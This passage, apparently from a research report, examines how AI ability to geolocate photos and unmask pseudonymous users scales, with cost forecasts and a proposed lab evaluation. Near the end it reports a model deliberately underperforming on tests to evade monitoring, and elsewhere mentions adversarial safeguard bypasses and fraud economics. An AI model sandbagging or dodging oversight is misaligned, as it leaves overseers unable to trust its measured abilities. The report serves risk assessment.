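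How much a technique or tool helps a model can depend on the model's size. In the examples collected by Wei and colleagues, asking a model to reason step by step helped only at around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models of a different design. In tests by Jay and colleagues, being able to turn a street camera helped GPT-4o much more than GPT-4o mini. A tool that barely helps a small model may therefore help a larger successor much more.

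The contribution of image zooming is harder to isolate because models in the *GeoGuesser Bench* tests could zoom, turn the camera and move along the road, and their scores reflect all three.

### Refusals that look like inability

A score can also jump because a newer model no longer declines to answer, which accounts for most of GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.2 on *GeoGuesser Bench*.

Refusals can also hide progress. Among the models tested by Grainge and colleagues, GPT-4.1 placed 61% of the social-media-like pictures within 1 km, o3 placed 37% and o4-mini placed 24%. But if o3 and o4-mini failed to answer at the same rate on these pictures as across all four collections, o3 was right in about 55% of its answers and o4-mini in about 62%, so the apparent drop from GPT-4.1's 61% almost disappears. This estimate is rough, because the failure rate on these pictures may have been different and the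 models may have declined the hardest ones.

Unlike the other causes, a developer can reverse this one without making the model less capable. It still matters to the public, because a product that starts answering gives its users an ability they did not have the day before. A model that often refuses also may not protect people from a researcher's agent. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, the agent that identified at least nine of 33 interviewed scientists needed no special tricks to get around safety mechanisms.

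### Where too few models were compared

A researcher cannot call a rise abrupt without knowing how far apart the models are in scale, and most developers do not disclose this. The GPT-4.1 results on worldwide street views look the most like classic emergence, because the smallest model placed almost no images within 100 km. But the improvement from the smallest model to the second would be slow if the second was 20 times the size and very fast if it was only twice the size.

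| Ability | Models compared | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating social-media-like pictures | Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters | 9%, 31% and 36% within 1 km | A large early gain, but not whether it came in one jump |
| Locating worldwide street views | GPT-4.1 nano, mini and full | 0.2%, 4.6% and 11.6% within 100 km | Growth from almost nothing, over unknown sizes |
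| Inferring attributes from Reddit comments | Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters | 51% and 66% correct | The small model already had the ability |
| Comparing two faces | InternVL3 with 1, 8 and 38 billion parameters | 62%, 72% and 73% correct | An early gain, then almost none |
| Naming the author of a Reddit comment | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | 17% and 31% correct | A large difference between two releases, cause unknown |
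| Linking accounts | No series of sizes | None | Nothing about size |

Attribute inference is the clearest evidence against sudden emergence, at least for models with 7 billion or more parameters. Qwen's geolocation improves by an average of ten percentage points per doubling of size up to 32 billion parameters, and by about four per doubling after that. These averages can't show whether the improvement was gradual, because they would be the same if the entire gain up to 32 billion had appeared at once at 20 billion. Each model was also trained only once, so the chance variation between training runs that Zhao and colleagues describe could account for part of any difference between models.

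### How harm can jump when skill does not

Harm can rise abruptly even if every ability improves smoothly, because a small drop in cost can make an attack worthwhile. Paleka and colleagues point to an earlier case in which easier searching changed the effect of public information. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results. The notice had been public all along, but a search engine could combine it with other information about him.

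Suppose one attempt to identify somebody costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. Each success then costs *c*/*q* on average, and an attacker who gains *v* from each success profits only if *c*/*q* is less than *v*. For the agent that Lermen and colleagues tested on Hacker News users, each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. Doubling the success rate lowers this figure as much as halving the cost of an attempt. Steady progress in either brings an attacker closer to making a profit.

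A fraudster who expects to gain an average of $20 from each person profiled would lose money at $284 per person, the cost of a professional's investigation in the contest run by Paleka and colleagues, and would still lose money at $25. At $16, the cost of the agent with the smaller budget, the fraudster would make $4 per person and could repeat the fraud on 100,000 people. The number of victims would therefore jump from zero to 100,000 as the cost fell from $25 to $16, after staying at zero through the much larger drop from $284 to $25.

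The same drop in price makes little difference to a victim whose stalker would have paid $284 anyway. It matters most to people who were safe only because no attacker expected to gain much from them. The rise in harm would be sharpest in mass fraud, where many potential victims are worth about the same amount to an attacker. If their value varies widely, the number worth targeting grows gradually as the price falls. Attackers also still have to contact their victims, collect the money and avoid arrest, however cheap profiling becomes.

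An attacker would also have to pay to develop the system, since 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues did not publish the details of their agent because of the risk of misuse. If development cost $50,000, the fraudster making $4 per person would need 12,500 victims to break even. If someone released a working system, most of that cost would suddenly disappear, and defrauding a few hundred people could become profitable with the same models.

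## Methods for forecasting the next models

A forecast of how well the next models will identify people has to cover cost as well as accuracy, because attackers can target more people when each attempt is cheaper, even if accuracy doesn't improve. Researchers mainly predict a model's test scores by extrapolating from the computation used in training, from how well the model predicts text, or from its scores on other tests.

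### Extrapolating from training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations.

The forecaster plots the scores of several models against the logarithm of their compute and extends the curve. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters usually fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off:

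log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log *C*

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *C* is the compute, and the forecaster estimates *a* and *b* from the data. The odds of a correct answer are *p* / (1 − *p*), and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies them by the same factor.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that *a* and *b* differ between model families, and that a family usually has only three to five models. Earlier sections show how inaccurate forecasts from so few models can be. The table uses the two smaller models in a family to forecast the largest, with model size as a proxy for compute. The face forecasts use a floor of 50%, the score from guessing.

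| Test | Models used | Model forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media-like pictures placed within 1 km | Qwen 2.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | 72 billion | 50% | 36% |
| Flickr pictures placed within 1 km | Qwen 2.5, 7 and 32 billion | 72 billion | 9% | 7% |
| Comparing two faces | InternVL3, 1 and 8 billion | 38 billion | 80% | 73% |
| Comparing two faces | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 and 7 billion | 32 billion | 92% | 70% |

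All four forecasts are too high, because the gains in these families came mostly between the smaller models. Fitting a curve through two points is crude, but few families have many more points to fit. Saxena and colleagues found that a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one in the same family, which is another reason to distrust a forecast from two neighbouring sizes.

More data helps with forecasting. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 results to estimate the best score developers can reach with a given amount of compute, rather than a typical model's score. For most tasks this limit stayed stable over time, so a curve fitted to older models also fit newer ones. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so a forecast based on older models would have been too low.

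Better training data is one reason the same amount of compute can produce more capable models over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better model designs and training methods as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their experiments were far smaller than a commercial training run, so the figures may not hold for the best models. Still, a forecast that considers only compute will miss such gains.

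Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A forecaster can extend that trend, but developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a particular model.

### From loss to a task score

Another approach splits the forecast in two. The forecaster first predicts the model's loss, its error at predicting text, and then predicts the task score from the loss. A typical formula for the first step is

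*L* = *c* / *C*^γ + *h*

where *L* is the loss and *h* is the part that no amount of compute can remove, because some text is unpredictable. If γ were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part by about 11%.

The second step is less dependable. Du, Zeng and colleagues found that models can do no better than guessing on some tests until their loss falls below a threshold. A forecaster can't predict the later improvement from the scores of models whose loss is still above that threshold.

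Forecasting from loss is harder when a model is trained further after its loss is measured. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. But he adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

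The same problem affected OpenAI's models, whose loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Within that period, the share of worldwide street views that OpenAI's models placed within 100 km of their true location rose from 4.0% for GPT-4 Turbo to 11.6% for GPT-4.1. A forecast based on loss alone would probably have missed most of this increase.

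Loss is also hard to compare between developers, who use different test texts and split text into tokens in different ways. OpenAI measures it on its own computer code. A model that predicts code better may well reason better about a photograph, but loss on code doesn't directly measure the model's knowledge of places, such as what their bollards and shop signs look like.

### Fitting scores to a capability index

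Observational scaling laws don't require knowing a model's compute. Ruan and colleagues developed the method on 77 publicly available models from 21 families. They collected the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks in subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and looked for patterns that most of the scores shared. One number per model, roughly its general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three numbers explained about 97%.

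The forecaster then fits a logistic curve that predicts performance on the task of interest from these numbers. The formula does not include compute, so the same curve can cover models from different developers, including commercial models whose size is secret.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. The method predicted scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, even though most of the models used to fit the curves did badly on them. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, whose scores the curves again predicted well. This is stronger evidence than the first test, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that did not yet exist.

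Their most relevant result for deanonymization is that curves fitted to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks. Programming ability mattered most, perhaps because programming and agent work both require a long series of correct steps. However, the test held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other, so its success could be partly luck.

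A small research group could use this method, because Ruan and colleagues found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models give nearly the same forecasts as the full set. Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on geolocation, and Mao and colleagues tested 23, so there may already be enough results to try fitting a curve for that task. The forecaster would first have to separate refusals from wrong answers. Tömekçe and colleagues observed that models rank similarly at profiling people and at general image understanding, which is an informal version of the same idea, based on only seven models.

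Epoch AI publishes a measure of general ability called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. The index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the calculation to better estimate the index's uncertainty, according to its *Our latest work*. Forecasters need those estimates because an error in a model's score also shifts the forecast.

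### A worked forecast of accuracy

In a hypothetical test, a model with an index of 100 correctly identifies 30% of the people, and a model with an index of 120 identifies 60%. What percentage should we expect a model with an index of 140 to identify?

The odds at 100 are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. At 120 they are 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5, which is 3.5 times as high. Another 20 points should multiply the odds by 3.5 again, to 5.25, which corresponds to an accuracy of 5.25 / 6.25, or 84%.

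This assumes that a good enough model could identify everyone. If only 80% of the cases are solvable at all, the forecaster should fit the curve to the share of solvable cases that each model gets right:

- At 100, the model solves 30 / 80, or 37.5%, of the solvable cases. The odds are 0.6.
- At 120, it solves 60 / 80, or 75%. The odds are 3, five times higher.
- At 140, the odds should be 15, so the model solves 15 / 16, or 93.75%, of the solvable cases. That is 75% of all cases.

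| Index | Everyone can be identified | Only 80% can be identified |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11% | 9% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 120 | 60% | 60% |
| 140 | 84% | 75% |
| 160 | 95% | 79% |

Both curves pass through the two measured points, so we cannot tell from those measurements which is right. Testing a weaker model would hardly help, because at an index of 80 the curves are only two percentage points apart. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling in some other way or wait to test a stronger model.

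Small measurement errors can also change the forecast a lot. In a test of 100 people, each measured accuracy could easily be off by five points. If the true accuracies were 35% and 55%, the forecast without a ceiling would be 74% instead of 84%. If they were 25% and 65%, it would be 91%.

The curve gives an accuracy for an index of 140 but not when models might reach that index. If the index rises 14 points a year, going from 120 to 140 would take about 17 months.

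### Why there is a ceiling

Some people leave too little public trace for any model to identify them. Singling out one person in the world takes 33 bits of information. If everything someone has posted supplies only 20, about 7,800 people fit the description, and a better model cannot narrow the group further. Other people post plenty of detail anonymously but appear nowhere under their own names, so there is no named record to match their posts to.

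Sometimes researchers know exactly the highest score a model can get on a test. In Desai and colleagues' peer-review test with a candidate list, this ceiling was 84% because the list was incomplete. A forecaster who saw only Claude Fable 5.2's score of 76% might mistakenly expect a better model to reach 90%.

More often, someone has to judge which cases are solvable. People tend to set the ceiling too low, since the agent in Paleka and colleagues' contest answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could. The ceiling can also rise if a person keeps posting or a former employer puts an old staff list online, and it can fall if someone deletes an account and nobody has kept a copy.

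The usual formulas need some adjustment for this. Ruan and colleagues' formula has a floor for lucky guesses but assumes that a strong enough model gets everything right. One index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both limits. It subtracts the score that guessing would earn from the model's score, then divides by the gap between the guessing score and the highest attainable one. If guessing earns nothing, this is the same as dividing by 80% in the worked example.

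### A worked forecast of cost

A cost forecast starts from the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI's research, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

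Paleka and colleagues' agent matched private investigators for $16 per investigation. If costs fell 13-fold in a year, the same result would then cost $16 / 13, or about $1.23. The version that cost $70 and answered 78% of the questions would cost about $5.38, less than the $16 version costs now.

The rate is uncertain. It ranged from 7-fold for some games to 19-fold for some mathematics, and it slowed the longer a level of performance had been available. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

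| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | $16 investigation after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Level of performance just reached (Roodman and Bye) | $0.21 |
| 13-fold | Average (Roodman and Bye) | $1.23 |
| 5- to 10-fold | *The Price of Progress* | $1.60 to $3.20 |
| 4.7-fold | Level reached two years ago (Roodman and Bye) | $3.40 |

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. That measure can overstate the savings if the cheaper model needs many more tokens to reach the same answer. The newer estimate uses the cost per question, which is closer to what someone running an agent pays.

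Even so, none of these benchmarks involves investigating a person, and some costs of an investigation, such as database fees, may not follow the trend. If $3 of the $16 went to searches and records, and only the other $13 fell 13-fold, the investigation would cost $4 after a year and could never cost less than $3. Database owners might also raise their prices once agents became their main customers.

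Websites can block automated visitors or require a login. An agent must then take more steps to find the same fact elsewhere, or do without it, and using a cheaper model does not remove these barriers.

Harder cases also cost more. The trend describes the price of a fixed score on a fixed set of questions, but an attacker who has found the easy targets will move on to people who have left fewer traces. If a person has to check the results, the cost of checking may not fall. Ten minutes of checking at the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour costs $12, almost ten times the forecast cost of the agent.

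### What could speed progress up

A forecast based on past trends will be too low if progress accelerates. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, along with *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist argues that developers should share this measure (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of these figures by the AI evaluation organisation METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

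The change has more than one possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the gain came from a backlog of research, and the fast rate may not last. OpenAI also used a small amount of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is an artefact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The more worrying possibility for forecasters is that the change will last, for example because AI has begun to help developers improve their training methods. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of such advances could come as early as 2027.

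Deanonymization won't necessarily improve seven times as fast. OpenAI's models gained a great deal of ability while their loss barely changed, and loss could also fall a lot with little gain in ability. Faster progress would mostly change the timing of the worked forecast. If the capability index rose at 28 points a year instead of 14, a model would reach 140 in about nine months instead of 17, but the curve would still predict the same accuracy at 140.

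Progress has also accelerated unevenly. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to older results and checked each curve's predictions against newer ones. On three of four measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

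The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also score geolocation guesses against a photograph's coordinates. It mostly can't check guesses about who is behind an anonymous account, because the right answer is known only for people who have revealed it. Direct training may therefore be more likely to speed up progress in geolocation than in linking accounts to people.

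According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. A trend line through the best model at each date follows whichever company is ahead, so it can hide a speedup at a competitor that is about to take the lead.

### What past forecasts got wrong

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

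Todd's predictions were more optimistic than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged low scores, not seeing that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On a logistic curve, the same doubling of the odds raises a score from 2% to about 4%, from 10% to 18%, and from 30% to 46%.

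This second mistake is easy to make with deanonymization. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by their views on films, their pipeline found 2.8% of them at 99% precision. If later models doubled the odds twice, the figure would rise to about 10%, and two more doublings would bring it to about 32%. The first increase might look too small to matter, although it would take as much progress as the second. It is not known whether recall would follow this curve, and many of those users may have written too little to be found.

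The record of past forecasts is a reason to give fast progress more weight than feels natural, but not to raise every forecast by a fixed amount. Todd scored forecasts for only one period, and the largest errors were in mathematics and programming. Forecasts of wider effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in employment or economic output by now. Someone predicting how often criminals will use deanonymization should therefore be more cautious about expecting fast change than someone predicting a test score.

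### The data a deanonymization forecast needs

The published formulas closest to a scaling law for deanonymization, by Rocher and colleagues and by Lermen and colleagues, describe how success changes with the size of the candidate pool, not with the ability of the model. The linking experiments by Lermen and colleagues, Li, and Ko and colleagues do not include a curve for predicting how much better the next model will do.

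To fit a forecasting curve, researchers would need to run the same linking test on 10 to 20 models from several families, ranging from ones that identify almost nobody to the best available. Each model would need a known score on a general index. The test would have to keep the people, the candidate pool, the required precision, the tools and the budget fixed, since a change in any of them could look like a change in ability. Researchers would also have to record refusals separately, along with the cost of each attempt, including fees.

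A larger test also gives a more precise estimate. A measured recall of 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way with 1,000 people, and by about ten with 100. Participants should include careful users as well as people who have openly linked their accounts, and they should confirm the answers themselves. To estimate the highest recall possible, a team that knows each participant's identity could check whether there is enough public evidence to connect that person to the account.

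Forecasters should fit the curve without the strongest models and check whether it predicts their results. They should also publish a prediction for the next model before its release. Tests on the open web would require rerunning the older models at the same time as the new one, because pages appear and disappear and search engines change. Without those reruns, forecasters could mistake an improvement in the search engine for an improvement in the model.

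## How laboratories could track the ability in dangerous-capability evaluations

The companies that build the models could collect most of this data themselves, because they have unreleased versions of each model and can test versions that don't refuse. They already run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm if it were misused or acted badly. OpenAI published tests on identifying people in 2023, but its current risk framework sets no threshold for that ability.

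### What OpenAI measured in 2023

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covered both people and places. To test whether the model would identify people, the company used public photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of its own employees to represent less famous people. OpenAI was able to make the model refuse more than 98% of these requests and to reduce its accuracy to 0%.

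Both figures describe what the product will do and don't show how many faces the model could recognise. The card also charts how well the model could match a person to a reference picture and name well-known celebrities and politicians, which comes closer to measuring ability.

OpenAI judged that GPT-4V could usually identify, at best, the city where a photo was taken. Alan Ritter, one of the researchers behind GeoRC, disputes this in a Georgia Tech article, saying that the group's tests showed such models to be state of the art at geolocation. Who is right depends partly on the kind of picture. In tests by Grainge and colleagues, the slightly later GPT-4 Turbo did well on images like those on social media and badly on street views from around the world. To track the ability, a developer therefore needs to test every model on the same kinds of pictures and publish the scores.

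### Which risks have thresholds now

Three years later, a short section on images in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and pictures. Even if some of those requests asked who was in a photograph, a safe response would not show whether the model could identify the person.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the abilities that the company thinks could cause severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds for three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for weapons or cyberattacks needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even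 during development.

The framework also has five research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not yet track in the same way. They cover long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. None of the eight categories covers identifying people or locating photographs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, lists the same three tracked categories.

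In 2025, neither Anthropic's framework nor Google DeepMind's had a threshold for deanonymization. Anthropic's framework set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Google DeepMind's covered those two areas as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, lists four risks that providers of the most capable models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers are also expected to look for other systemic risks, which the EU's AI Act defines broadly enough to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. Privacy and data protection are fundamental rights under EU law, so a provider could reasonably add mass deanonymization to its list, but it is not one of the four risks that every provider must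 assess.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's frontier AI law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still bases its approach to the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework.

### Does deanonymization meet the criteria?

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. Mass deanonymization meets some of them better than others:

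| Criterion | How well mass deanonymization fits |
|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could lead to severe harm by a path someone can describe | Partly. The paths to fraud, stalking and repression are clear, but few lead to harm on the required scale |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm | Mostly. Tests can measure identification well, but not what an attacker does next |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Doubtful |
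| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably, for linking accounts and writing dossiers. Face search already existed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once or nobody can undo it | Mostly. A victim can move house, but cannot make an attacker forget a name |

Severity is the hardest criterion to meet. A fraudster who took $20 from each victim, as in the earlier example, would need 10 billion victims to cause $200 billion of damage, which is more than the world's population. At $2,000 each, it would still take 100 million victims. A stalker who finds one person can cause a death, but the framework's threshold is in the thousands.

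Political repression is the most plausible way to reach that number. A government that identified 100,000 anonymous critics and killed or gravely injured 3% of them would harm 3,000 people. Many governments can already order a platform to reveal who owns an account, so a model would matter most where the platform is abroad and refuses, or where the government wants to identify thousands of people secretly.

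The ability could count as new under OpenAI's criterion even though, as Lermen and colleagues accept, a skilled investigator could use the same clues. The criterion also covers outcomes that were previously impossible at the same scale or cost.

How much one company achieves by restricting an ability that its competitors also offer depends on the task. At geolocation, an open model, which anyone can download, nearly matched GPT-5.2 on one collection of pictures. But the open model that Desai and colleagues tested was far behind Claude Fable 5.2 at identifying who wrote peer reviews. A safeguard on the strongest model would therefore limit authorship identification much more than geolocation, at least until open models catch up.

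Laboratories also have legitimate uses to protect. Grainge and colleagues mention disaster response, navigation and geography teaching. By September 2023, 16,000 blind and partially sighted people were testing a Be My Eyes app that used GPT-4V to describe their surroundings, and requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, as a sighted person would. OpenAI decided to let the app describe faces without naming anyone, but said it hoped to find a way to let blind people identify others too.

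These arguments favour measuring the ability regularly without treating it like a biological weapon. It fits OpenAI's research categories better than its tracked ones, because the research categories cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria for tracking. For each research category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve measurements and share summaries where feasible.

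A company could also publish the scores without changing its framework. The Astra system card reports results on health questions and factual errors, neither of which is a tracked category, and compares them with those of earlier models. A table of identification scores could appear alongside these results.

### Ability and willingness

*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reveal as much about a photograph's location as people consider appropriate. Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should be shared in ways that fit the setting it came from. For example, someone who posts a picture of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas probably doesn't mind others knowing where it was taken, but someone who photographs a political protest may not want to help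 others find the people in it.

The VLM-GeoPrivacy test uses 1,200 photographs from public collections, chosen because they include sensitive features such as bystanders, children or visible personal details. Human annotators decided whether a model should give each picture's exact location, only its city or country, or neither. When models were asked open-ended questions about where the pictures were taken, the best of the 14 tested, o3, matched the annotators' choice 49.7% of the time. Choosing among the three options at random would match it 33.3% of the time.

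The table shows how five of the models responded to a direct question:

| Model | Placed within 1 km | Revealed too much | Revealed too little | Gave a location when annotators wanted none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 48% | 7% | 84% |
| o3 | 25% | 39% | 11% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 44% | 10% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% | 30% | 22% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 12% | 39% | 20% |

Yang and colleagues counted refusals as the largest possible error, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored worst at geolocation under that rule. Of the pictures it placed within 200 km, it placed 75% within 1 km, compared with 59% for GPT-5. This doesn't prove that Claude is the better model, since it may have answered mostly when the picture showed a famous landmark, but it does show that its 10% score is a poor measure of its ability.

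Results for the same model also varied with how the researchers asked. When they narrowed the location down over several turns, o3 placed 31% of the pictures within 1 km, up from 25%. With an adversarial method meant to bypass safeguards, it placed only 9%, because it refused much more often. GPT-5 refused less with both methods, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 29% to 31% and 32%. A model's highest score is the best available estimate of its ability, but a better method could still raise that score.

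Larger models and those trained to reason were clearly better at working out where pictures were taken, but not reliably better at judging when they should. GPT-4.1 mini matched the annotators slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (48.5% versus 46.3%). Yang and colleagues think smaller models are less sure of the location and so abstain more. If so, smaller models seem discreet partly because they are less able, and this discretion will disappear as models improve unless developers train for it directly. Showing GPT-5 three examples of good judgement on similar pictures reduced its rate of revealing too much by 24.9%.

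VLM-GeoPrivacy measures willingness to answer better than it measures ability. The models may have seen some of the pictures in training, which matters less for testing willingness than for testing ability. The annotators also had to guess what the photographers intended. Two annotators agreed well on a sample of 200 pictures, but they could both have guessed wrong.

### A workable evaluation

A laboratory could build a much better test of ability than most outside researchers can, because it can pay volunteers and remove the model's refusals. Lermen and colleagues chose not to test their method on truly pseudonymous Hacker News and Reddit accounts. A laboratory could fill that gap by recruiting volunteers who have such accounts and can confirm whether each answer is correct.

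OpenAI's use of its own employees in 2023 is a precedent, but employees of an AI company probably have more written about them online than most people. A better sample would include people with little online presence, careful users of pseudonyms, and residents of countries that models have less information about. Volunteers can't consent for the friends and relatives who appear in their pictures and posts. The team would have to get those people's consent too or leave them out, and delete anything else the model uncovers.

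The volunteers should take new photographs after the model's training cutoff and keep them offline until the test is over, so that the model can't have memorised them and an agent can't find them through image search. Each test needs some new photographs, because later models may train on any that become public. Keeping another part of the set fixed and secret would make successive models easier to compare.

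The tasks should form a ladder, from naming a country to naming a person:

| Task | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Name the country of a photograph | Share correct |
| Find the city | Share within 25 km |
| Find the street | Share within 1 km |
| Infer age, occupation and other attributes | Share matching the volunteer's own answers, compared with always giving the most common answer |
| Match two accounts in a fixed candidate pool | Recall at 90% precision |
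| Name the owner of a pseudonymous account on the open web | Precision, recall and cost per correct name |

Tasks of increasing difficulty can track progress both in weak models, which may score zero on the last task while improving steadily on the others, and in strong models, which may reach the maximum on the first while still improving on the last. The results also show which step limits a system. If it can infer attributes accurately but can't match accounts, a better search tool might suddenly make it dangerous.

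The test also needs cases with no right answer. The team could write posts in the voice of invented people, so that every name the model gives is wrong. Without such cases, a model that always guesses would seem better at identifying people than it is.

The main score should come from a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI runs many of its published safety tests without the finished product's filters, but the model can still refuse because it was trained to. To measure ability, the company would need a version never trained to refuse, or one retrained to answer. Testing the public product on the same cases would then show how much protection the refusals give.

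A model might also hide its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted. The Preparedness Framework calls for either finding a test method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's real score.

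Each task needs a fixed budget, because more money can raise the score, as it did for the agent built by Paleka and colleagues. Testing at two or three budgets would show whether a new model is more able or just cheaper to run. Human experts should attempt some of the same cases, with the same time limits and access to AI tools. This would be the expensive part, since professional investigations of 200 volunteers would cost $56,800 at $284 a case, but the laboratory could reuse the experts' results for later models.

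Running the models costs far less. Lermen and colleagues spent under $2,000 on all their tests of the web-searching agent. At their highest price of $4 per person, testing 1,000 volunteers would cost $4,000, so a laboratory could afford to repeat the test several times during training and again before release. It should also repeat the test whenever it adds a major tool, such as web search, to an existing model. Forecasters could use the results to predict the next model's scores.

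A laboratory can publish its scores without publishing the system that produced them. Lermen and colleagues described their attack only in general terms and withheld the agent, its exact prompts and its tool settings. Outside testers would still need access to the laboratory's versions of these to check that it had tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability.

### How many people and pictures

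A test with more items can detect smaller changes in the ability. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 200, this is 0.069, so a measured score of 50% is consistent with a true score anywhere from about 43% to 57%.

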